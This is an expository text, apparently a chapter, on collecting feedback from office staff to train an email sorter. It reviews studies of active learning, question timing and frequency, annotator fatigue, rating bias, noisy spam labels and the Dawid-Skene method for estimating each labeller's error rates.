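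Both annotators were linguists with field experience. The expert had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related language. The non-expert had never worked on Uspanteko and relied on a dictionary, but he had training in annotation. Office staff, by contrast, more often know the subject but lack that training.

The system chose clauses in text order, at random or by uncertainty, and the annotators worked with or without the model's suggested labels. Each annotator labelled 560 clauses in each of the six resulting conditions, switching condition after every ten clauses so that practice would help all six about equally. The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and the non-expert 8.0.

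Baldridge and Palmer compared the models' average error over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours) of labelling. Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling gave 5.8% less error than random selection for the expert and 6.6% less for the non-expert. With suggestions, it still gave 4.5% less error for the expert, but 9.1% more for the non-expert.

The non-expert did just as well with uncertainty sampling and no suggestions as with random selection and suggestions, the combination the paper concludes was best for him. Compared with labelling in text order without suggestions, the first cut error by 19.2% and the second by 18.6%. He did badly only when he had both uncertainty sampling and suggestions. This makes sense because uncertainty sampling picks the cases where the model's suggestions are least reliable, and a non-expert is poorly placed to reject them.

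The annotator's labels matched the original annotations about 74% of the time under random selection and 60% under uncertainty sampling. The model's suggestions barely changed these rates, so extra labelling mistakes alone cannot explain why the suggestions hurt the model. They may have slowed him down on hard clauses, or replaced his scattered errors with the model's systematic ones.

The results also depended on how annotation effort was measured. In a simulation on the same language with a perfect annotator, uncertainty sampling reduced error by 7.9% relative to random selection when effort was counted in clauses, but by less than 5% when it was counted in morphemes, because the method tends to pick longer clauses. Even with a perfect annotator, the gains per word were only 1.6% to 2.5% for Danish, Dutch and English, and Swedish showed a small loss. With the real annotators, the non-expert's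 best set-up looked better than the expert's when effort was measured in morphemes, but clearly worse when it was measured in time.

Palmer et al. (2010), in the companion paper *Computational Strategies for Reducing Annotation Effort in Language Documentation*, say that two people are too few to settle how experts and non-experts differ in general, and that the suggestion menu sometimes made the right label harder to find. They also report that uncertainty sampling gave a particularly large boost on morphemes the model had not seen before, for both annotators and in every condition. An office might therefore use uncertainty sampling to help its model learn unusual kinds of mail, sending the few doubtful messages to someone who knows the subject, without suggested folders.

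### When a question is worth its cost

Herde and colleagues define the general aim as minimising the combined cost of the model's mistakes and the labelling. With users who can walk away, there is a further cost, because a question may use up some of their willingness to answer later ones. This gives a simple rule. Ask when

*chance of a useful answer × value of that answer > user's time + cost of future answers lost*

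The last term is the chance that this question makes the user stop answering for good, multiplied by the value of the answers they would otherwise have given.

In an invented example, a question takes a clerk 15 seconds to answer and carries a 1% chance that she never answers another. She would otherwise answer 100 more, each saving the office a net 120 seconds of refiling, or 12,000 seconds in total. A 1% chance of losing that saving is an expected loss of 120 seconds. The question is therefore worth asking only if it is expected to save more than 135 seconds of refiling, enough to cover that loss and the 15 seconds spent answering.

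| Message | Chance of a useful answer | Value if useful | Expected gain | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear order | 90% | 10 seconds | 9 seconds | No |
| Invoice in a slightly unusual layout | 60% | 200 seconds | 120 seconds | No |
| Refund request, of a kind that arrives daily | 60% | 300 seconds | 180 seconds | Yes |

The invoice is the interesting case. A system that counted only the clerk's 15 seconds would ask about it and come out behind.

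If the clerk has a fixed 1% chance of stopping at each question, she gives 100 answers on average. At ten questions a day she lasts an average of ten working days, and at one a day she lasts 20 weeks, so spreading the questions out delays the improvement without increasing the expected total. Individuals vary a good deal, and about half will have stopped by the 69th question. All 20 staff together would give about 2,000 answers, which equals the number of messages that arrive in two days. If better selection raises the average value of an answer by half, the total value of the answers also rises by half.

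Asking more often can yield fewer answers in total if it makes each question more likely to drive the clerk away. If the chance of the clerk stopping after each question is 1% at one question a day but 4% at ten a day, the slower pace yields an average of 100 answers and the faster pace only 25. Asking more often yields more answers if the clerk leaves for reasons unrelated to the questions, such as changing jobs. If the clerk has a 1% chance of leaving each day whatever the system does, ten questions a day would yield an average of 1,000 answers and one a day only 100.

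A designer who cannot estimate all these quantities can use two thresholds instead. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a migraine-warning system that alerts the user when its confidence is above the upper threshold, stays silent when it is below the lower one, and asks questions only in between. The trial had only one participant, so the paper illustrates the design but does not show how well it works.

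### How often people will put up with being asked

The best test of how often to ask comes from HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on distracting websites. When users visited such a site, HabitLab could prompt them to choose how strong an intervention they wanted, from none to one that might close the page. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, randomly assigned 1,108 users to see this prompt on all, half, a quarter or none of their visits, and followed them over 528 days. When the prompt did not appear, the extension used the person's last answer.

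The table gives the rate at which users left, relative to users who saw the prompt every time. The last column is a rough calculation from those rates. It assumes that people in each group visited the sites equally often and left at a steady rate.

| Visits with a prompt | Relative rate of leaving (95% confidence interval) | Relative number of prompts before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
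| 50% | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.08) | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.92) | 0.32 |
| 0% | 0.93 (0.78 to 1.12) | 0 |

Only the 25% group differed significantly from the group that saw the prompt every time, leaving at about three-quarters of that group's rate. If prompts were the only reason people left, and each carried the same risk, the rate would have been a quarter, so most people evidently had other reasons to leave. People who never saw the prompt did not stay longest, but the intervals overlap too much to show that occasional prompts are better than none. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that an occasional prompt reminds people that the program is there and gives them a sense of control.

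Prompting on every visit drove some users away sooner, but the last column shows that the average user still saw about three times as many questions before leaving. A designer who cared only about the number of answers might therefore prompt on every visit. In HabitLab, though, the extra answers improved predictions only slightly. By assuming that people would repeat their last answer, the researchers could predict their choices with 96.1% accuracy when asking at most once an hour and 92.8% when asking at most once a week. That difference is too small to justify losing users of the whole program.

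Users answered the prompts in a median of 1.55 seconds, and visits with a prompt were no longer or shorter than visits without one. Even so, many users told the researchers that they had uninstalled HabitLab because the prompts annoyed them. The annoyance of a question may therefore be a greater burden than the 15 seconds in the office example.

In a separate study of 644 HabitLab users, a second prompt let people choose when they would see the question again. The most popular choice was the next visit, favoured by 44% of users. Giving people this control did not appear to improve retention.

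HabitLab's users had installed it to change their own behaviour, and each answer took effect at once. An office clerk who answers a question about a refund request mostly helps her colleagues, and the help comes later. She may well lose patience sooner than HabitLab's users did, and her answers may become less accurate before she stops answering altogether.

### Finding a good moment

Asking the same question at a better time can make people more likely to answer. In *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2021) tested this with an iPhone app that coached 83 people to walk more. Each person took part for three weeks. The app sent 2,023 opening messages in total, such as "Good morning", and began coaching only if the person replied.

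For each message, the app randomly chose whether to send it at a random time or let a model pick the moment. The model used information such as the time of day, the phone's battery level, whether the phone was locked and whether its owner was walking or in a vehicle. One version of the model was trained on data from an earlier group of users and stayed fixed. The other kept adjusting to each person's replies, and the app used it only after that person's first week. If the model classified the moment as bad, the app tried again every five minutes for half an hour and then sent the message anyway.

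People replied within ten minutes to 28.4% of messages sent at random times and 39.2% of those timed by the fixed model. They eventually replied to 65.6% of the randomly timed messages and 73.6% of the model-timed ones, so the model increased quick replies more than total replies. With the adaptive version, people replied to 32.8% of messages within ten minutes, not significantly more than with random timing. Its results seemed to improve from day to day, but that trend was not significant either, and a software fault limited it to 241 messages.

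The comparison probably overstates the models' benefit. When a model had rejected every moment for half an hour, Mishra and colleagues counted the eventual message as randomly timed. The control group therefore included some moments that a model had already marked as unpromising, which would have lowered the group's response rate. The researchers argue that half an hour after a random time is still a random time, but that would be true only if the model were useless and its rejections were unrelated to whether people respond.

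Other results on timing are mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 680,000 people responded up to 49% faster to notifications that arrived at breaks in their activity. They also cite a stress-management trial in which "intelligent" timing made no difference to how people interacted with notifications.

All these messages interrupted people who were doing something else. In the office, it is easier to ask while the clerk already has the message open. She has done most of the reading by then, so answering takes her a few seconds, and no model is needed to predict whether she is free. The system can still be selective by showing the question only when the open message has a high uncertainty score.

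### Learning which questions get answers

How likely people are to answer also depends on the question itself. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, built a system that learned at the same time which questions people were likely to answer and which answers would be useful. It posted questions, such as what kind of dessert a picture showed, under people's photographs on Instagram and used the replies to train a model that answers questions about images. Crowdsourcing workers checked every question before it was posted.

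The system scored possible questions on the image model's uncertainty, as in ordinary active learning, and on a prediction, based on earlier questions, of whether people would reply with the information requested. The researchers also ran one version that used only the uncertainty score and another that used only the predicted replies. The experiment lasted eight months, and each version could ask at least 200,000 questions.

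When the system scored questions on both uncertainty and predicted replies, the share that got an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. With uncertainty alone, the share fell to 12.3%, and the questions drifted towards long, difficult ones, such as whether the tools in a photograph were designed for left- or right-handed people. With predicted replies alone, the system got the most answers, but its questions remained easy ones about colours and the time of day, and its image model did not improve.

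The combined system reached 39.4% accuracy after 236,000 questions and about 70,000 answers. The uncertainty-only version levelled off at 31.4% after nearly 275,000 questions and about 30,000 answers. Per answer, the two learned about equally fast. The combined system did better because people answered more than twice as many of its questions.

This strongly supports multiplying the value of an answer by the chance of getting it. The version that optimised only for value got too few answers, and the one that optimised only for getting answers collected many uninformative ones. However, Krishna and colleagues added the two scores. A weighted sum can still favour a question that everyone will answer but whose answer has no value, which multiplying the scores would rule out.

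The experiment does not show how the same people respond to repeated questions. The system learned from single encounters with a very large number of people, so it lost very little when an owner ignored a question. In the office, the same 20 people will be asked for months. If the clerks never answer questions about job applications, a system that learns from their behaviour will stop asking about them, although the clerks may simply not have seen the questions. The office would then have to get those labels some other way, perhaps by giving the person who handles recruitment ten minutes a week to supply them.

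## Measuring and limiting fatigue

The office will question the same 20 people for months, and they will change during that time. Someone who labels messages for an hour without a break gets tired, but usually recovers after a night's sleep. Over weeks or months, people also lose interest in the task, and sleep doesn't restore it. Meanwhile they gain practice, so they may answer faster and better than they did at the start. All three changes can happen to one clerk at once, and the system has only its records of her answers to tell them apart.

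### Signs in the records

The table shows what one would expect in the records if each change happened alone. It is reasoning, not measurement.

| Record | Tiring within a session | Losing interest over months | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | Shorter or longer, normal again next day | Shorter | Shorter |
| Runs of identical answers | Longer late in a session | Longer from the first question | No change |
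| Agreement with own earlier answers | Lower late in a session | Lower throughout | Higher |
| Share of questions answered | Falls during the day | Falls from month to month | No change |

Shorter times appear in every column, so speed alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A clerk whose answer time drops from 15 seconds to 6 may have learned where each supplier prints the order number, or may have stopped reading.

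Runs of identical answers look more telling, but their length depends on the mail as well as on the clerk. If messages arrive in random order, the average run for an attentive person is

*1 ÷ (1 − the sum of the squared shares of the folders)*

With five equally common folders, the expected average run length is 1.25. If half the mail is orders and the other folders take 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it is 1.48. On a day when 80% of the mail is orders, it is about 2.9, even if the clerk labels everything correctly. An alarm therefore has to compare her runs with the mix of mail on the same days, which the audit set can supply.

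A more direct check is to show people a message they have already labelled and see whether they give the same answer. Even rested, careful people often don't. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes a task of grading how clearly webcam pictures showed Mount Fuji. One of the researchers relabelled 232 pictures after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Of the pictures given a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a line between good and poor views. People can therefore disagree with their own earlier labels because the categories have no sharp boundaries, so only a fall from a person's usual level of agreement suggests fatigue.

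Detecting such a fall takes many repeats. Suppose a clerk normally agrees with herself 90% of the time and the office wants to detect a drop to 80%. To have an 80% chance of doing so with a conventional significance test, she would have to relabel about 200 messages before the drop and 200 after it, which would itself tire her. If the office pools the results from all 20 staff, each person needs to relabel only about ten messages per period. That is manageable, but the office will learn only whether the staff as a whole have become less consistent.

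### Recruited annotators who tire or improve

Agreement fell as runs grew longer in a study of three university students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, gave the students seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May and recorded the time of every label. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by choosing at random and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, any two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last. Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention but doesn't show the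 decline.

The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. For two of the three students, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement also dropped most steeply. Harder tweets are an unlikely cause, since neither a tweet's length nor whether it mixed in a related language made much difference to agreement.

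Speed and agreement changed at different times. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. The students' pace had levelled off by the time agreement fell sharply, and they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. An alarm based on speed would have gone off in the second batch, when the labels were good, and missed the fall in agreement in the fifth.

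The runs are weaker evidence of fatigue than they appear. By the formula above, the finished dataset's mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6 in random order, so 1.8 is not far from what an attentive student would produce. Runs would also have grown even without fatigue if the later batches contained more neutral tweets.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for the 2,148 labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly. But three people who reach the same tweet within the same minute hundreds of times are probably sitting together, and although the software hid their labels from one another, they could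 still talk. Part of the decline in agreement may therefore reflect the students starting to work alone. The later batches also ran into coursework deadlines, and the last took a month. Since the decline took ten weeks, it looks more like lost interest or competing work than tiredness within a session.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes fatigue within a session. Five trained annotators searched political tweets for unstated premises or conclusions and wrote them out, at about seven or eight tweets an hour. They consistently reported that they worked noticeably less well after two hours in a day. Nobody measured the drop, and the task was exceptionally demanding, so the two-hour limit may not apply to easier labelling. A clerk who answers ten questions a day at 15 seconds each spends two and a half minutes on them.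 That is unlikely to tire her, but she may already be tired from six hours of other work.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) looked for benefits of practice. They asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. Everyone labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

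On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among the non-experts went from 0.290 to 0.286. The change for all 25 people together was not statistically significant, and the experts' gain is small enough that it too could be chance. There is slight support for an improvement from another test, in which a language model was shown 30 labelled dialogues as examples. Its score for overlap with the annotators' majority labels on other dialogues was 0.536 with second-round labels and 0.521 with first-round labels.

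Annotators' average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. This may be partly because they recognised repeated dialogues, though they also sped up on the new ones in between. All the groups became more certain of their answers, but the non-experts' agreement didn't improve, so the office shouldn't treat confidence as a sign of skill. Practice didn't make the work feel lighter either, since the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6.

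This study defined an expert as someone who knew the subject, so the accounts clerk counts as an expert on invoices. If the result holds more widely, practice might help her label invoices more consistently, while the receptionist might only get faster. But the annotators had written definitions, training and a question session after the first round, and office staff who get none of these have less to learn from.

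### Users who were asked to rate their meetings

All those annotators had agreed to label for a research project. *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness* (Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from lay users at work. After some online meetings, Microsoft's software asked participants to give one to five stars for how effective the meeting was and how included they had felt. As the survey went on, fewer people responded, and a larger share of those who did gave four or five stars.

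Meetings might have been getting better, so the researchers tested whether the survey itself was responsible. In a two-week trial, they randomly assigned about 4,600 users to see it after 1%, 5% or 15% of their meetings, or after 15% but never twice within seven days. People with the seven-day pause were the least likely to give five stars on both questions, and frequent surveys without a pause could push ratings up. The groups' meetings should have been equally good on average, so the timing of the survey evidently affected the answers.

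Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. People who saw the survey after only 1% of meetings must have seen it least, yet they gave more perfect ratings than the group with the pause. Either a guaranteed gap has an effect that a low average frequency doesn't, or some of the difference is chance. In a separate analysis of people who had seen the survey equally often, perfect ratings also became less common once seven days had passed since the last request, but only by 1.6%.

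The form also encouraged generous ratings. In its first version, anyone who gave fewer than five stars got a second page with 13 possible improvements to tick. In a randomised experiment with about 8,000 users, removing that page reduced the share of perfect ratings. Some users had probably learned that giving five stars was the quickest way to finish. The office would create the same incentive if "yes, right folder" completed the question but "no" opened a form.

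Hosseinkashi and colleagues discarded any survey completed in less than four seconds, which cut the share of perfect ratings by 14 percentage points. This drop shows only that quick answers are more often favourable. The researchers regard it as an improvement in the data, but somebody who thought the meeting went well has little to consider before clicking. The same threshold would also not suit every task. Four seconds for two questions is two seconds each, and HabitLab's users typically answered their one familiar question faster than that, so a similar rule would have discarded more than half of their answers.

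People with more meetings in a day responded less and gave more perfect ratings. Those whose next meeting began within five minutes also responded less but gave lower ratings, so time pressure doesn't always make ratings more favourable.

Much of the generosity in the ratings did not come from repetition. Overall, 82% of respondents gave five stars for effectiveness. In a single email survey sent to 2,000 employees, the researchers gave half the recipients phrases running from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective" instead of stars. Their answers varied far more than the star ratings, and the response rate did not change significantly.

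These effects probably run in the same direction for office mail, but their size won't carry over, because a meeting rating is an opinion and most mail has a right folder. Tired staff would probably answer fewer questions and accept a larger share of the suggestions they do review, which is the equivalent of giving five stars. Suppose staff review a random 500 suggestions each month, of which about 50 are wrong. If they reject 45 in January and 20 in June while the audit set still shows 10% errors, the drop comes from a change in how staff review, not in the sorter's accuracy.

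### Losing interest over months

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, an online community whose members talked and acted by typing text. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Members could reward or punish it with a typed command, and a hug counted as a weaker reward. Cobot became more likely to repeat the actions that earned rewards.

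In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer rewards and punishments and 15 gave 50 or more. The most active trainer gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few people to do most of the training. To prevent any one person from determining Cobot's behaviour for everyone, they had the program learn each person's preferences separately and combine those of whoever was present. Most people gave too little feedback to reveal any clear preference.

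Over the months Cobot received less and less feedback, and its average reward, the usual measure of success for this kind of learning, fell. But it had learned what its most active trainers liked. The most active of them favoured "roll calls", a word game in which people announce that they share some feeling, and Cobot's learned policy for that person chose roll calls 99% of the time. That person's feedback declined anyway, and so did the feedback of a second dedicated trainer whose tastes Cobot had also learned.

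Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline: members' tastes changed as the novelty wore off, and satisfied members saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour they liked. They consider the two trainers strong evidence for the second reason. The trainers' records are compatible with it, but would look much the same if both people had become bored with training a program.

The office can partly separate fatigue from model improvement by comparing the number of corrections with the number of errors, estimated from the audit set. For example, staff might have made 40 corrections a day when there were 100 errors, and now make 20. If the model now makes 50 errors a day, staff still correct 40% of them and have less to correct. If it still makes 100, they correct only 20%, so their effort has halved.

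Even people who buy a learning device for themselves lose interest. The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes its owners made, without asking them anything. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households, ten of which also kept a diary for three weeks. Many owners were enthusiastic at first. They adjusted the temperature from their phones, checked what the thermostat had learned and deleted what they didn't like. Once the schedule suited them, most paid less attention to it.

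Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) returned to nine of the households for *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, 12 to 21 months after the owners got the thermostat. Use had dropped after the first few months, and people had settled into habits that missed chances to save energy. Both studies were small and relied on self-reports. The original participants were mostly technically skilled and fairly affluent, and had paid $249 when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Like HabitLab's users, they had chosen the product themselves, whereas office staff are given the sorter.

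Inattention does the most harm when a system learns a one-off change as a routine. One owner turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the thermostat began to do so every day. He had been happy with it in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. An owner who still checked the schedule could delete such an entry, but one who had stopped checking would live with it, and the thermostat would receive no signal of the error.

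To address this problem, Yang and Newman propose exception flagging, in which the system learns from ordinary behaviour but people can mark particular actions for it to ignore. A clerk who files a complaint under Other until a colleague returns could tick "just this once". This would add no work on normal days. However, people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, and Yang and Newman did not build or test the feature.

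### How well the remedies are supported

A week's pause between requests is the best-supported way to limit fatigue, because Hosseinkashi and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with people doing their ordinary jobs. HabitLab's randomised trial also gave some support for asking less often. The Hosseinkashi trial was too short to show whether a pause keeps people willing to answer for a year. An office could still adopt the pause, though it would get fewer answers. With 20 staff, it could still ask somebody every day.

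Session limits are based mostly on annotators' self-reports. The two-hour limit from Pastor and Oostdijk's campaign is reasonable for people who label all afternoon, such as those preparing a large audit set, but it is irrelevant to a clerk who answers a few questions between other tasks.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest a rest or a discussion of difficult cases when the average run exceeds 1.8 labels. They also suggest starting each batch with a few tweets that everyone has already labelled. They based both ideas on their records and did not test them. With a threshold of 1.8, office staff would take a break whenever orders dominated the mail. Repeating messages is the better suggestion, provided the office pools the results across staff.

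The evidence that varied tasks reduce boredom is little more than anecdote. Isbell and colleagues planned to give Cobot new actions to keep it interesting for the community, and some of the students who graded pictures of Mount Fuji said they enjoyed looking for particular scenes. Neither group of researchers compared varied work with uniform work. Variety could also hurt, because a clerk who switches between sorting mail and rating draft replies has to remember two sets of rules.

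Game elements have been the subject of more research, and Bible and colleagues cite controlled studies in which leaderboards made people do more work without improving its quality. Their own comparison is less informative. Over seven sessions, 22 labellers, nearly all of them students and all paid by the hour, graded pictures with or without a shared display of progress and rankings. The two most comparable sessions were both remote:

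| | With game display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 8 | 7 |
| Median active time | 118 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Time from start to end of session | 4.1 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Labels per active hour | 397 | 415 |
| Exact agreement with the reference labels | 50% | 51% |

Bible and colleagues consider the longer active time with the game display promising, but warn that the sessions were not randomised. The session with the display was also longer, which weakens the evidence further. The median labeller was active for about 48% of that session and 55% of the one without the display, so people may have worked longer only because the session stayed open longer. The session without the display also began with repeated server restarts, which probably discouraged people from staying.

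If game elements do increase the number of labels, they suit tasks where every extra label is useful and somebody checks the quality. Ranking office staff by number of corrections would reward clerks for moving messages that were already in the right place, and would favour those whose mail the sorter handles worst.

A system can get more feedback by performing badly. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately made a learning agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent's performance suffered. In the office, this would mean misfiling mail on purpose to keep the staff alert, which would harm customers.

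Other methods try to choose the right person at the right moment. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a recommender that ranks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue before assigning them a question. Adding mood and fatigue to past accuracy reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and the simulation made fatigue worsen their performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. A method that has each annotator's fatigue level as an input would be expected to do well in such a simulation. In a real office, the system would first have to estimate how tired each clerk was from ambiguous signs such as speed and run length.

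## Judging which feedback to believe

Some of the staff's answers will be wrong, however well the office times its questions. A sorter trained on all of them learns the mistakes too, but throwing out every doubtful answer wastes the little time that staff had to give. To separate good feedback from bad, the office has to estimate how reliable each person is on each kind of mail. It also has to decide how to treat the messages that nobody touched, which far outnumber the corrections.

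### Why people give wrong answers

Some wrong answers are slips, as when a clerk drops a message into the folder next to the one she meant. Others come from misunderstanding a category. A new member of staff who thinks that Complaints is for angry letters will misfile every polite complaint. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020), a J.P. Morgan paper on learning from busy users, also mentions that people who resent automation may mislabel things in protest. Groups can organise to misuse ratings, and a polite chatbot user may thank it even when it has failed at the task.

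People also forget. *What Impacts the Quality of the User Answers* (Bison, Zhao and Giunchiglia, 2024) measured how often people get an easy question wrong. A phone app asked University of Trento students every half-hour where they were, what they were doing and who was with them, and gave them 12 hours to reply. When a student answered "at home", the researchers compared the phone's GPS position with the student's address and counted the answer as wrong if the two were more than 50 metres apart. Of 7,624 answers, 730 (9.6%) were wrong.

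The main predictor of a wrong answer was the delay before the student began to reply, which averaged 43 minutes for wrong answers and 38 for right ones. Bison and colleagues write that students who delay forget where they were, and that they clear a backlog of questions by giving the same answer several times in a row, which makes mistakes more likely. The delay depended heavily on what students were doing. The median was 10 minutes when they were chatting or on social media and 27 in their free time.

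Delay is still a weak guide to whether any single answer is right. The median delays were only two minutes apart, at 19 and 17 minutes, and the full statistical model accounted for about 13% of the variation in answer quality. A rule that discarded late answers would lose many right ones and keep many wrong ones. Some of the 730 answers counted as wrong may not be the students' mistakes, because the researchers accepted GPS readings with an accuracy radius of up to 100 metres, twice the error threshold. Someone who replies to "Where are you?" after 40 minutes may also mean either where they are now or where they were when asked.

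Corrections a clerk makes while tidying folders on Friday afternoon deserve a little more suspicion than those she makes while reading each message, because by then she is working from memory and through a backlog.

Time pressure causes errors even when the answer is obvious. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, asked 18 volunteers to label pictures of cats and dogs, with four seconds for each screen of one, three, six or nine pictures. Once the model had enough examples, the screen showed its guesses already selected, and any guess the volunteer left unchanged went into the training data as a label. The feedback was fairly accurate with one or three pictures, worse with six and worse again with nine. Presumably everyone could tell a cat from a dog, so many of the wrong labels must have been guesses that a volunteer did not change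 in time.

Sometimes two people give different answers and neither is wrong. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) studied messages that some recipients reasonably call spam and others want, which it named gray mail. Even a perfect filter does badly on such mail if it has to treat all users alike. With a simple model of each user's preferences added, the filter caught up to 40% more spam. That solution suits personal mailboxes, but in a shared inbox every message has to go in one place, so if two clerks disagree about refund requests, the manager has to make a rule. Until she does, any method built to find a single correct folder will mark one of the clerks as unreliable for holding a defensible opinion.

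### What wrong labels did to spam filters

Spam filtering is useful for studying how users' mistakes affect a model because one large collection of mail has both careful labels and labels from ordinary people. The organisers of TREC, a series of public tests of search and filtering software, labelled 92,189 messages for their 2005 spam test. A website called SpamOrHam then showed visitors random messages from the collection and let them click "This is Spam", "This is Ham" (wanted mail) or "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006).

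In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) found that noisy feedback could harm or even break the leading filters, including recent TREC winners. They modified the filters to tolerate wrong labels, which worked when the errors were uniformly random, but the errors real users made remained a problem.

A year later one of the two authors partly took this back. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, argued that errors in the labels used for scoring had distorted the earlier result. They trained 17 filters on the SpamOrHam visitors' labels and scored each against several sets of labels. The best filter's error rate was 6.8% against a second set of visitors' labels, 1.8% against the organisers' labels, and 0.85% against labels made by combining all the filters' outputs.

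The filter's error rate of 0.85% was lower than that of the labels it had learned from. Two visitors' labels for the same message disagreed 10% of the time. If each visitor errs independently at a rate *e* on a two-way choice, two of them disagree at a rate of 2*e*(1 − *e*), so 10% disagreement means each was wrong about 5% of the time. The filter could be more accurate than its labels because scattered mistakes partly cancel out, as long as the model doesn't fit every one of them. A version that fitted its training labels more closely had an error rate of 5.4%.

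There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.85%. The filters helped to produce the labels they were tested against, and Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge a risk of "group think". They also define the truth as whatever most visitors would say, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* reports that errors in spam labels depend on the content of the message, which suggests that people do share mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz make a good case that a well-tuned filter can tolerate a few per cent of mostly scattered errors, but the office can't assume the same about refund requests if half the staff misfile them in the same way.

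Their argument about scoring applies to the office's audit set. If the sorter is wrong on 10% of messages and a careless auditor is independently wrong on 5%, the two will disagree on about 14%. The sorter will then look worse than it is, so the auditor has to be clearly more accurate than the sorter.

### A table of errors for each user

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their method gives each user a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. In the office, the table has a row for each correct folder and a column for each folder the user might choose. The accounts clerk's row for complaints might show that she files 90% of them correctly and puts 5% in Invoices.

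The method estimates the tables and the true labels in turn:

1. Guess the right folder for every message, for instance by taking a majority vote among the people who labelled it.
2. Treat the guesses as true. For each user, count how often they chose each folder for each kind of message, and fill in their table. Count the share of mail in each folder as well.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each folder for every message.
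4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability of a folder is proportional to

*share of mail in that folder × chance that user 1 would give the label they gave if that folder were right × the same chance for user 2 × …*

Suppose the clerk puts a message in Invoices, while the receptionist and a temp both choose Complaints. Assume that these are the only two categories and are equally common. The clerk chooses Invoices for 95% of invoices and 5% of complaints. The other two each choose Complaints for 70% of complaints, but also for 40% of invoices. Multiplying the probabilities of the three choices gives 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the message is an invoice and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is a complaint. The message therefore has an 86% probability of being an invoice, although the vote was two to one for Complaints.

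The tables can make even wrong answers useful. If the temp always swaps Orders and Invoices, her labels are as informative as correct ones once her table shows the habit. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' simulations, 15 users labelled every item and were wrong 75% of the time, yet Dawid and Skene's method recovered every true label. The method could learn the pattern in their errors because the simulated users confused labels in pairs, but real users' errors are less regular.

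An office has less data to work with. Each person's table for five folders contains 20 independent numbers, which makes 400 for 20 staff. The method also needs several people to label the same messages, but usually only one person deals with each message. Having three people label a sample would provide the overlap but triple the work of labelling it.

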